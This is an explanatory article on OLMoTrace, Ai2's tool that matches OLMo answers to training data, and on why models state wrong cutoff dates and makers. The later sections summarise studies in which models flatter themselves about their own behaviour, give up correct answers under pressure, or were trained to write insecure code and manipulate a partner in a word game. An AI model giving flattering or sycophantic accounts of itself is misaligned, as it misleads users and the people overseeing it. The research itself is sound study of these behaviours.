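# OLMoTrace and the Source of OLMo's Claims about Its Knowledge Cutoff and Identity

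## How OLMoTrace matches a model's answer to its training data

OLMoTrace is a search tool that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released in April 2025 for OLMo, its family of language models. The tool finds runs of words in an OLMo model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data, and it displays the documents that contain them. Ai2 can offer this because it publishes all of OLMo's training data, which few developers do for their models.

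HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* describes an early use of the tool. OLMo 2 13B, a model with 13 billion adjustable parameters, said its knowledge ended in August 2023. The date was false, and Ai2 used OLMoTrace to trace it to post-training data.

It is odd that a model can produce such a date, because training keeps no record of which documents went in or when people wrote them. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Some developers put the date in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's question. Ai2's model card *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct* prints the default prompt for Ai2's demos, which gives OLMo's name and maker but no date. Under that prompt, a date in the answer has to come from the weights. The model may have learned a sentence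 about cutoffs during training, or it may have pieced a date together from events in its training data, and the answer would read the same in both cases.

### Training stages and cutoff dates

Ai2 builds an OLMo 2 model in three stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text, over 95% of it from the web. This stage uses 90 to 95% of the computing for the base model, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025). The second, mid-training, uses the remaining 5 to 10% and draws on more carefully selected data: higher-quality web pages, academic papers, questions and answers, and synthetic mathematics problems.

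Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Ai2's announcement *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations; direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. Post-training data is a natural place for conversations in which an assistant describes itself, though web pages can contain them too.

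"Knowledge cutoff" has at least three meanings, which are often confused. The *documented cutoff* is the date the developer gives for the newest training data. For the 32B model, it is December 2023, according to Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0325 32B*. That date doesn't fit all the data, because the mid-training data that Walsh and colleagues describe include a copy of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange from 30 September 2024. The *stated cutoff* is the date the model gives when asked. The *effective cutoff* is the date up to which tests show that the model knows a given source or subject, so one model can have several.

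The term "effective cutoff" comes from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024). They collected monthly versions of some 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is roughly how poorly a model predicts a text, and the month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For three models trained on an open dataset called the Pile, that month was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the dataset. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on articles from 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the open datasets for the reason and found that new web crawls contain a lot of old text, and that the filters meant to remove duplicates let near-copies through. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone adds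 that the team tried the same methods on some closed models but could not verify the findings there.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) list all three dates together for several dozen models. To find the effective cutoff, they asked each model 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the event date after which its answers abruptly got worse. Where the table below gives two dates, they found two such drops.

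| Model | Documented cutoff | Stated cutoff | Effective cutoff in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (Meta) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

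The stated cutoff of gpt-oss-120b is almost three years earlier than the documented one and two years earlier than the one the test found. For GPT-4o, all three dates match, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that the model denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onward. But a correct date is not evidence that the model looked anything up. Tracing a stated date to its source, whether the date is right or wrong, requires the training text.

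### The text behind OLMo 2

For OLMo 2 that text is public, along with the weights, the training code, the logs and thousands of intermediate versions of the models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give the size of the collection that the tool searches for OLMo 2 32B Instruct:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion | 99.2% |
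| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion | 0.7% |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion | 0.035% |
| Total | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion | 100% |

Liu and colleagues counted the tokens in the table with the tokenizer from Meta's Llama 2. OLMo 2's own tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary, splits the same pre-training collection into 3.9 trillion tokens. The mid-training row leaves out every source that pre-training had already covered; the full mid-training collection holds 843 billion tokens by Ai2's count. The table measures the amount of distinct text and doesn't count repeat passes, though the 32B model went through the pre-training collection about one and a half times.

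Post-training supplies roughly one in 2,900 training tokens. Sentences about a knowledge cutoff are most typical of this stage, but someone looking for the source of one by reading samples from the whole collection would almost never reach it. OLMoTrace avoids this problem by searching the whole collection at once.

At launch, OLMoTrace covered OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and the smaller OLMoE. The three models share their pre-training and mid-training data but differ slightly in post-training, so the tool searches a separate post-training set for each.

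### From the answer to the documents

The tool first divides the answer into tokens and then works through five steps.

OLMoTrace first finds the *maximal matching spans* in the answer. A span is an unbroken run of tokens, and to qualify it must appear, token for token, at least once in the training data. It must also be self-contained, which means that it doesn't begin or end in the middle of a word and that a full stop or line break can come only at its end. Finally, it must be maximal, which means that it isn't part of a longer span that meets the other two conditions. This keeps fragments of a match from being counted as separate matches.

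Most of what survives is of no interest, because ordinary phrases turn up everywhere in 4.6 trillion tokens. Step two keeps only the spans with the lowest *span unigram probability*, the product of the frequencies of their tokens:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = p(t_1) \times p(t_2) \times \dots \times p(t_n)$$

Here p(t) is the probability of drawing token t at random from the training data. Each further token makes the product smaller, and a rare token shrinks it more than a common one. Six tokens that each make up a thousandth of the data give 10⁻¹⁸. Four rarer tokens, at one in a hundred thousand each, give 10⁻²⁰, so the shorter span ranks ahead. Liu and colleagues had earlier tried keeping simply the longest spans, and the documents that came back were less relevant. The number of spans kept depends on L, the length of the answer in tokens:

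$$K = \lceil 0.05 \times L \rceil$$

That is one span for every twenty tokens, rounded up.

In step three, the tool retrieves up to ten documents for each span it has kept, choosing ten at random if there are more. In step four, it merges overlapping spans into a single highlight and excerpts from the same document into one entry in the list.

Step five ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine scoring formula that ignores word order. A document scores higher the more often it contains the query's words, though each repetition adds less, and rare words count more than common ones. BM25 also adjusts for length so that long documents don't score higher just because they contain more words. OLMoTrace uses the user's question and the model's answer together as the query, and measures how rare a word is only among the retrieved documents. It groups the documents into high, medium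 and low relevance by score and colors them accordingly. Each highlight in the answer takes the color of its highest-scoring document. The user sees 80 tokens around each match and can open a 500-token excerpt.

### One lookup in a sorted index

An answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible spans, and the simplest method for the first step would compare each one with all the training data. OLMoTrace avoids this by using infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built on a *suffix array*.

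A suffix of a text is the part from some position to the end. Their toy example is the string "aabaca", whose six suffixes, in alphabetical order, are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The suffix array records this order by storing each suffix's starting position, which takes far less space than storing the suffixes themselves. Suffixes that begin the same way are next to each other, as in a dictionary, so the first four entries give every position where "a" occurs.

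The sorted order also helps when a search fails, and OLMoTrace relies on this. For example, "abacb" is not in the toy list, but it would sort between "abaca" and "aca". It shares its first four letters with "abaca" and only its first with "aca". No other entry can share more than four, because an entry that did would sort closer to "abacb". A single failed lookup therefore finds the longest match, "abac".

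For each token of the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest span starting there that appears verbatim in the training data. It looks up the rest of the answer from that token in a sorted index of the training text. The full text is almost never there, so OLMoTrace compares it with the two entries on either side of where it would fall and takes the longer match. These lookups are independent, so they run in parallel. A final pass from left to right discards any span that ends no later than an earlier one, because the earlier span contains it.

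The index is far too big for a computer's working memory, so it stays on solid-state disks, and their speed limits how fast OLMoTrace can search it. Ai2 has split the index into 12 parts. For each token of the answer, OLMoTrace halves the search range about 40 times in each part, with two disk reads each time, or about 960 reads in total. The disks can do 80,000 reads a second, so the lookups for a 100-token answer take about 1.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use, on a machine without graphics processors, the expensive chips that run the models. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds.

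### A date on its way through the tool

The following answer is an invented illustration. A user asks a model for its knowledge cutoff and gets: "My training data runs up to March 2022. I may therefore not know about anything that has happened since then, so please check recent events against an up-to-date source." Count it as 40 tokens. The tool will keep two spans, because 0.05 × 40 is 2. (For a 458-token answer the product is 22.9, and the tool keeps 23.)

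Suppose first that some post-training conversation contains the opening sentence exactly. The lookup that starts at "My" then matches at least as far as the full stop. No span may run past a full stop, so the whole sentence is a single maximal span. Its length makes its unigram probability very low, so it has a good chance of being one of the two spans the tool keeps. If 400 conversations contain the sentence, the tool fetches ten of them at random. BM25 then ranks those that mention training data and recent events near the top, because they share words with the question and the rest of the answer.

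Suppose the training data contain the sentence only with a different year. The match that starts at "My" then ends after "March". But "up to March 2022." may well occur in an unrelated document, such as a company's accounts, and the lookup that starts at "up" finds it there. Both spans are maximal, and they overlap. If step two keeps both, step four merges them, and the user sees the entire sentence highlighted although no single document contains it. The user can tell that the date and the words before it come from different places only by opening the documents.

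A sentence about the cutoff can also have an exact match but get no highlight, because step two selects spans with rarer words instead. This is a real possibility in a long answer on several subjects, where the 23 places go to the least probable spans anywhere in the answer.

### Tracing and retrieval

OLMoTrace searches the training data after the model has written its answer from its weights alone. It is easy to confuse with a chatbot that cites its sources because the two look similar on screen. Chatbots such as Perplexity, however, use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system first searches the live web for documents and then gives them to the model to use in writing its answer. Hannaneh Hajishirzi of Ai2 described that order in The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*, and Jiacheng Liu, the tool's lead researcher, added that OLMoTrace does not intervene in the response.

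A chatbot with retrieval could answer a question about its cutoff by finding the developer's model card and copying the documented date, and its citation would show where the date came from. OLMo produced its date without retrieving any document. OLMoTrace afterwards lists places in the training data where the same words occur, but Liu and colleagues caution against reading those documents as the cause of the answer or as support for it.

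Liu told VentureBeat that the method works on any model for anyone who has the model's training data, so a company with a closed model could run the same search internally. Ai2 has kept the tool, now spelled OlmoTrace, for its next generation of models, Olmo 3, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in November 2025.

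## What Ai2 found about OLMo's cutoff date and identity

OLMo 2 13B gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, four months earlier than the December 2023 date in *OLMo 2 1124 13B*, Ai2's model card for the base version. The error was much smaller than gpt-oss-120b's, and with OLMo, Ai2 could look for the source of the error.

HKUST Library places the source in post-training data and adds that the finding led to refinements in the 32B model. According to The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*, the wrong date came from examples in "fine-tuning data". That phrase can mean supervised fine-tuning alone or all of post-training, so the two accounts agree but don't establish which stage the examples belonged to.

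Neither account quotes the question, the model's full answer or the matched words. The wording matters because a matching document can be about something else, as with the invented March 2022 answer. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents that OLMoTrace displayed for the 98 conversations in their speed test, on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The top-ranked documents scored 1.82 on average, and 63.3% of them scored 2 or 3. The rest were on a different topic or a broader one.

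A match for "August 2023" alone would therefore be weak evidence, much weaker than a match for a whole sentence about a cutoff. Ai2 probably found something closer to the whole sentence, because it then changed the data to target mentions of a cutoff.

HKUST Library presents the case as an example of catching hallucinations, which it says the tool does by flagging output that has no verbatim match. The false August 2023 claim doesn't fit that explanation, because Ai2 found it in the training data. A user who took a highlight as a sign of truth would have trusted the wrong date.

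### How a wrong date could enter the data

When Ai2 announced the 32B model, it wrote that the mentions of a cutoff came "from the synthetic data generation process". Synthetic data is text that language models write for training. Ai2 used it in both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, so a cutoff date could have entered the training data at either stage.

For supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 trained the 7B and 13B models on 939,104 prompts with answers. It combined existing collections with synthetic ones made by the PersonaHub method, in which a language model receives a short description of a person and writes a request that such a person might make. A model also writes the answer, and it may add a remark about itself. For example, an answer about who runs a company might begin "As of my last update in" some month. That month may be right for the model that wrote the answer,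 but training on the sentence teaches OLMo to give another model's date as its own.

This is the most likely way OLMo picked up the August 2023 date, though Ai2's announcement doesn't name a model that the date came from. If so, the false date could also appear in answers to questions unrelated to cutoffs.

The preference data had a similar weakness. Ai2 collected about 377,700 prompts for the 13B model and gathered answers from 20 models of different families and sizes, plus some from development versions of OLMo 2. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. The answer with the highest average rating became the "chosen" one, and Ai2 picked a "rejected" one from the rest. Training moves the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

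GPT-4o's ratings were a weak safeguard against borrowed cutoff dates, because an answer could be helpful and accurate on its subject and still contain a date that was wrong for OLMo. Some of the rated answers also came from OLMo 2's own development versions. If supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model a false date, the model could repeat it in an answer that GPT-4o rated best, and the next round of training would reinforce it.

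The last stage, reinforcement learning, is a less likely source. It trained the model to solve mathematics problems and follow instructions, such as limits on the form of an answer, and neither task rewards giving a cutoff date.

### What Ai2 changed for the 32B model

Ai2 filtered out examples that mentioned a date cutoff from the supervised fine-tuning data and from the chosen answers in the preference data. It released the results as new datasets, Tulu 3 SFT Mixture 0225 and OLMo-2-32B-pref-mix-0325. Ai2 did not mention filtering the rejected answers in its announcement. Filtering those was less necessary because preference training steers the model away from them.

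Ai2 made the change because it had noticed that these mentions were correlated with unwanted behavior. The models made up cutoff dates and opened answers with "As an AI language model...". Ai2 reported this as a correlation. The change from the 13B to the 32B model may or may not show that the mentions caused the behavior.

The new fine-tuning mixture, which Ai2 also used for a 1B model, has 866,138 prompts, 72,966 (about 8%) fewer than before. Not all of the removed prompts mentioned a cutoff, because Ai2 also filtered its synthetic math questions in the same revision. It had a model solve each problem five times and kept only the problems on which a majority of the solutions agreed. The drop is therefore only a rough upper limit on the number of cutoff examples that Ai2 removed from this mixture.

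Ai2 deleted the examples instead of correcting the date in them, which removed a source of wrong dates but did not train the model on the right one. Someone who asks the 32B model for its cutoff may still get a date pieced together from web text. HKUST Library mentions the refinements but does not report the 32B model's later output.

Ai2 announced the 32B model on 13 March 2025, almost four weeks before it released OLMoTrace on 9 April, and the March announcement doesn't mention the tool. If the trace led to the filter, Ai2 must have had a working version in-house by March. Jiacheng Liu's account in VentureBeat's *What's inside the LLM* supports this. Liu said that while Ai2 was building OLMo 2, it found out through OLMoTrace that some of the post-training data "was not good", and that the team was already using the tool to improve its data.

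In the remark VentureBeat quotes, Liu doesn't mention cutoffs. Only HKUST Library's summary directly connects the August 2023 trace with the 32B model. Still, the summary, Liu's remark and the filter are consistent with one another, and it is reasonable to accept that the trace played a part. How large a part is harder to judge, since staff could also have noticed the false dates by talking to the model.

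### Where the case appears

Ai2 published the cutoff case in *Going beyond open data*, its April 2025 announcement of OLMoTrace. The case is not among the three case studies in the research paper, though the paper's abstract lists hallucination among the things OLMoTrace can help explore. Liu and colleagues also list "understanding hallucinations" among the tool's uses in their release note on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

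In the fact-checking study, OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in web documents, and the user can open the original page to judge how reliable it is. In the creative writing study, OLMo generated a Tolkien-style story containing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in a piece of hobbit fan fiction. For the mathematics study, Liu and colleagues used a problem from AIME, an American competition for school students. OLMo solved it correctly, and one line of its solution, calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears verbatim in the post-training data.

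The mathematics study is the closest to the cutoff case, because in both the match was in post-training data. However, the line about 210 was correct, so nothing needed fixing. Unlike the three studies, the cutoff case follows an error from the answer to the data and then to a revised dataset. But it lacks the detail of a research paper, such as a count of the matching examples or a comparison of the two models' answers.

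### What Ai2 wrote for its models to say about themselves

Neither the paper nor HKUST Library's list of examples from the announcement includes an OLMoTrace result for an answer about OLMo's name or maker. The library's list covers Lady Gaga's career, the cutoff date, a poem and a combinatorics problem. The evidence about identity is the example conversations that Ai2 has released, which show what Ai2 wanted its models to say but not where a particular answer came from.

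OLMo's claims about its name or maker are also harder to trace than its claims about its cutoff date. The default prompt for Ai2's demos supplies both the name and the maker, so a model that answers "I was built by Ai2" there may only be repeating the prompt. OLMoTrace could still highlight that sentence if it occurs in the training data.

Ai2 released one set of these conversations, tulu-3-hard-coded, with Tülu 3, the post-training recipe that OLMo 2 follows. Ai2 uses "hard-coded" to describe answers that its staff fixed in advance. The set's release with Tülu 3 doesn't by itself show that OLMo 2 learned from it. The set has 24 distinct prompts, which the file repeats several times. Fourteen are about the model, its makers or its competitors, such as "Who built you?" and "Are you ChatGPT?". The others are greetings, blank messages, a string of random characters, two requests for pictures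 made of typed symbols, and a question about the model's favorite drink.

None of the prompts in this set are about a knowledge cutoff, and none of the answers include one. So even if OLMo 2 was trained on this set, the August 2023 date can't have come from it.

The set has errors of its own, and most of them come from age:

| Prompt | Answer in the set | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Can you tell me about OLMo? | A model with 70 billion parameters, due in early 2024 | Ai2 released OLMo 2 in November 2024 with 7 and 13 billion; the largest OLMo 2 has 32 billion |
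| How are you trained? | Pre-training, instruction tuning and preference tuning | Leaves out the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 |
| Are you better than Claude or LLaMa2 Chat? | Hard to compare; see a 2023 paper on the first Tülu models | The paper does not describe Tülu 3 |
| What is your favorite drink? | No preferences, but "partial to kombucha" | Contradicts itself |

The answer about OLMo was presumably a fair forecast when someone at Ai2 wrote it, but it was out of date by the time Ai2 reused the text in a later release. The August 2023 claim probably has a similar history, except that the sentence moved from one model to another. It may have been correct for the original model.

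Age doesn't explain the kombucha answer, which reads like a joke by the person who wrote it. The answer denies that a language model has preferences about drinks, then gives one in the same sentence, "if I have to be honest". The reply to "Are you Tulu?" has a similar tone, suggesting that people who leave out the two dots over the u may be lazy.

When asked its name, the assistant in this set replies that it is Tülu, named after a cross between a Bactrian camel and a dromedary. That is correct for a Tülu model but wrong for OLMo. In Ai2's *olmo 2 hard coded*, the assistant instead introduces itself as OLMo, explains that the name stands for "Open Language Model", and adds that it echoes ELMo, an earlier language model, and not the muppet. If Ai2 had trained an OLMo model on the OLMo set and the model repeated that explanation word for word, there would be an exact match for OLMoTrace to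 find.

Ai2 also has a version of the identity examples with a system prompt before the user's question. The prompt identifies the model as OLMo 2, built by Ai2, and then includes the words "Your date cutoff is November 2024". The user asks whether the model is open source, and the answer, which doesn't use the date, is identical to the one in the Tülu 3 set.

A system prompt is a sensible place for a cutoff. The model only has to copy the date, and the developer can correct it without retraining anything. But this date is eleven months later than the one on the model card, which leaves OLMo 2 with four dates that someone could take for its cutoff:

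| Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | The 13B model's answer |
| December 2023 | The model cards for the 13B and 32B base models |
| 30 September 2024 | The copy of Stack Exchange in the mid-training data |
| November 2024 | The system prompt in the identity examples |

Ai2 released the 7B and 13B models in November 2024, so whoever wrote the prompt may have given the release date instead of the cutoff. The date could also refer loosely to when Ai2 finished assembling the data. A model that repeated the date would be following its prompt but contradicting its model card.

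## How far a model's statements about itself are learned text

Developers write identity examples because a model can learn its maker's name, like its cutoff date, only from text in its training data or prompt. That text can be false, out of date or about another model, and the model repeats it just as fluently when it is wrong.

Even researchers who think that models can introspect accept this argument for names, makers and dates. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) argues that models know some things about themselves that their training data doesn't contain. But it gives "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as an example that probably doesn't qualify, since the statement is likely to be in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) makes the same point about a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language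 model". Training on that description is enough for the model to repeat it without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey counts such a statement as ungrounded because it doesn't depend on the fact it describes. OLMo's August 2023 date was ungrounded in this sense and also false.

### Dates that belong to other models

If models learn their stated cutoffs from text, some should give dates that were correct for a different model. The dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected fit this prediction. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave September 2021, which matches OpenAI's documented cutoff for it. Both of OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss models also gave September 2021, which was wrong for them. OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, gave the same date, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two dates.

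Text copied from ChatGPT explains why models from several developers give the same early cutoff month as gpt-oss-120b. ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, and its answers have probably ended up in a lot of training data. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-120b's early date reflects very cautious training or poor self-assessment, but neither explains why the other models give the same month.

The argument may have an exception. A model could in principle work out its cutoff from the latest month whose events it can answer questions about. Binder and colleagues mention that an honest model could answer a similar question, whether it has knowledge of news from the last 90 days.

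The models in the test don't seem to have worked out their dates this way. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 as its cutoff, yet it averaged 1.52 out of 2 on questions about events up to April 2023. Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters both gave 9 November 2023, but the smaller model's knowledge dropped off in January 2024 and the larger model's in February 2023 and May 2024. It seems more likely that both learned the date from the same sentence than that they estimated the same day from different knowledge.

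### No single date to report

A model that estimated its cutoff well would arrive at its effective cutoff, which can be far from the documented one. To explain such mismatches, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for copies of the Wikipedia articles in their test. For each article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents, counted how many characters differed between each document and every monthly version of the article, and assigned the document to the month with the closest version.

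Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents found in the RedPajama data were versions from before 2023. These older versions were often duplicated, while articles in the March 2023 copy typically appeared once. The developers of the Falcon models excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web data, but the data still contained copies of its articles from other websites. The model trained only on that data best predicted article versions from around January 2020.

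Removing duplicates can also shift a model's effective cutoff. The Pile includes its copy of Wikipedia three times, which is why models trained on it match the copy's date so closely. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier and less sharp effective cutoff. They also tested the first OLMo, whose data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 and 20 web crawls. Its effective cutoff was later than those of RedPajama and Meta's LLaMA, but all three leaned toward April 2019, the date of a web crawl they shared.

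Even for news events alone, a model can have several partial cutoffs. The first of the two drops that Pęzik and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4 was much smaller than the second:

| Date of the events | Average score (0 to 2) | Questions the model declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

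They suggest that Anthropic trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of later text. This is a guess about a closed model, and the refusals make it harder to check because a model may decline a question it could have answered. The April 2024 date the model gave matches neither drop.

### Models that name the wrong developer

Models also get their maker wrong, even though that fact, unlike a cutoff, has one clear answer. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about identity and found that seven (26%) misdescribed themselves. The most common error, at 63% of the cases, was naming the wrong creator. The test was strict, since it counted a model as confused after one wrong answer.

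Li and colleagues then checked whether the models that misidentified themselves were relabeled copies of other models. They found that the outputs differed too much for that and attributed the errors to hallucination. Their comparison doesn't rule out that a developer trained its model on some text from another model, which could pass on a name without making the two models write alike. When the Chinese company iFlytek's Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, the company gave a similar explanation, that common datasets contain material about OpenAI. By the time of the test, Spark made no mistakes and answered every identity question with the same prepared introduction.

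Some newer models still name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models did so, including at least one from Ai2.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) found a much wider range, from 0% to 82% of conversations, across 16 models. But its 12 prompts were meant to cause errors. They hid the question about identity in stories, puzzles or pictures, and a second model asked up to three follow-up questions if the answer was evasive. Krishna and Jain expected the models to answer direct questions adequately, so the 82% rate shows how easily a model can be pushed into errors about its identity and doesn't predict what an ordinary user would see.

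The rates also fell between versions, from 61% in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and from 74% in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect, but haven't confirmed, that the developers trained the newer versions more heavily on their identity.

### What the argument does not cover

The argument so far assumes that a model can learn a fact about itself only from text. That is true of its history, but people also ask models how they tend to behave and what is going on inside them, and a model might have other sources for those answers.

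| Subject of the self-report | Example | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| History | "Ai2 built me", "My knowledge ends in August 2023" | Training text or the prompt |
| Dispositions | "I tend to take risks" | Text, or the effect of training on the model's own behavior |
| Present internal states | "I notice a thought about bread" | Text, or the state itself |

The dispute over self-reports is about models' dispositions and internal states. Claims about knowledge cutoff and identity concern a model's history, and evidence that models can report on their dispositions and internal states wouldn't make those claims more reliable.

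### Behavior that no one described to the model

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that a model can describe a disposition without copying the description. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way, using examples that never named the behavior, then asked the models about it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the experiments on open models.

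In one, the training examples had the model choose risky gambles over safe payments. In another, they had it write code with security flaws. In the third, the model played a game in which it had to get someone to say a secret word without saying the word itself. The questions afterwards were direct, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" Bozoukov and colleagues counted the answers that correctly described the trained behavior:

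| Trained behavior | Correct self-descriptions |
|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% |

No sentence in the fine-tuning data says that the model takes risks, so the model can't have copied the answer from there. This is an exception to the argument that a model's statements about itself are learned text.

It is less clear how much self-knowledge the effect involves. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of it by adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations. A constant push toward risk might make a model choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, without the model examining its behavior. The self-description would still be accurate and would still come from the model's own training.

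### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues designed a test that another model could also take. They asked a model to predict a detail of its own response to a hypothetical prompt, such as the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on such questions about itself, and GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. If only training data mattered, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama's responses at least as well as Llama did.

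On types of task that neither model had trained on, each predicted its own answers better than the other did. Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. For GPT-4o's answers, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers leveled off at about 35%.

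In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, so at least some of the predictions had changed with its behavior.

The ability was narrow. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they failed to predict details of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would back down when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions about itself were right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5% of the time.

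*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) makes that last result look more important. Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on self-descriptions that users and developers care about, such as how often a model would lie under pressure or give up a correct answer when a user objects. They measured each model's behavior in many situations, asked it to predict how often it would behave that way, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates (1 means the patterns match perfectly and 0 means they don't match at all).

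| Who or what the prediction was about | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| "Capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each predicting its own behavior from the questions | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself therefore predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI in general, and less well than other models' answers about themselves. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Without the test questions, models estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic AI agent's. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any school or university subject.

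Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text and describe that picture when asked about themselves. This extends the learned-text argument to many claims about dispositions. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because the tasks are different. A model asked about its next word on one prompt can partly compute that word while answering, but no single computation contains its rate of giving in across hundreds of conversations.

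Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models' predictions improved for the kind of question used in the training. But the training also changed the models' behavior, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before it.

The experiments with risky choices and insecure code are harder to explain this way, since a general idea of AI assistants wouldn't include writing insecure code. Most likely, a model can report a strong tendency that training has just added, but has little basis for reporting the weaker tendencies that distinguish it from other assistants.

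### Reports on injected concepts

Conversation alone can't show whether a model is reporting an internal state, because it could be imitating the many people in its training data who describe theirs. Lindsey therefore directly changed a model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer while processing text, and checked whether its reports changed too. To represent a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt about that word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the representation to the model's activations while it answered.

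The prompt was the same on every trial, so its text didn't indicate whether a concept had been injected. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models reported one. Injecting concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often, which is evidence against a general bias toward agreeing.

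Small models do show that bias. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about an injected thought with a factual question whose correct answer was no. Across 40 settings, injection pushed both answers toward yes by almost exactly the same amount. This result does not overturn Lindsey's finding, since Claude Opus 4.1 is far larger and passed a similar check.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of trials and Llama on 31.7%, and neither reported one when nothing had been injected. But the rate of correctly naming the concept never exceeded 14% at any layer, and 75% of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple".

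Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual and then make up its content. They also found some of the detection suspect. At one of the better settings, injection led Qwen to say on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often than that.

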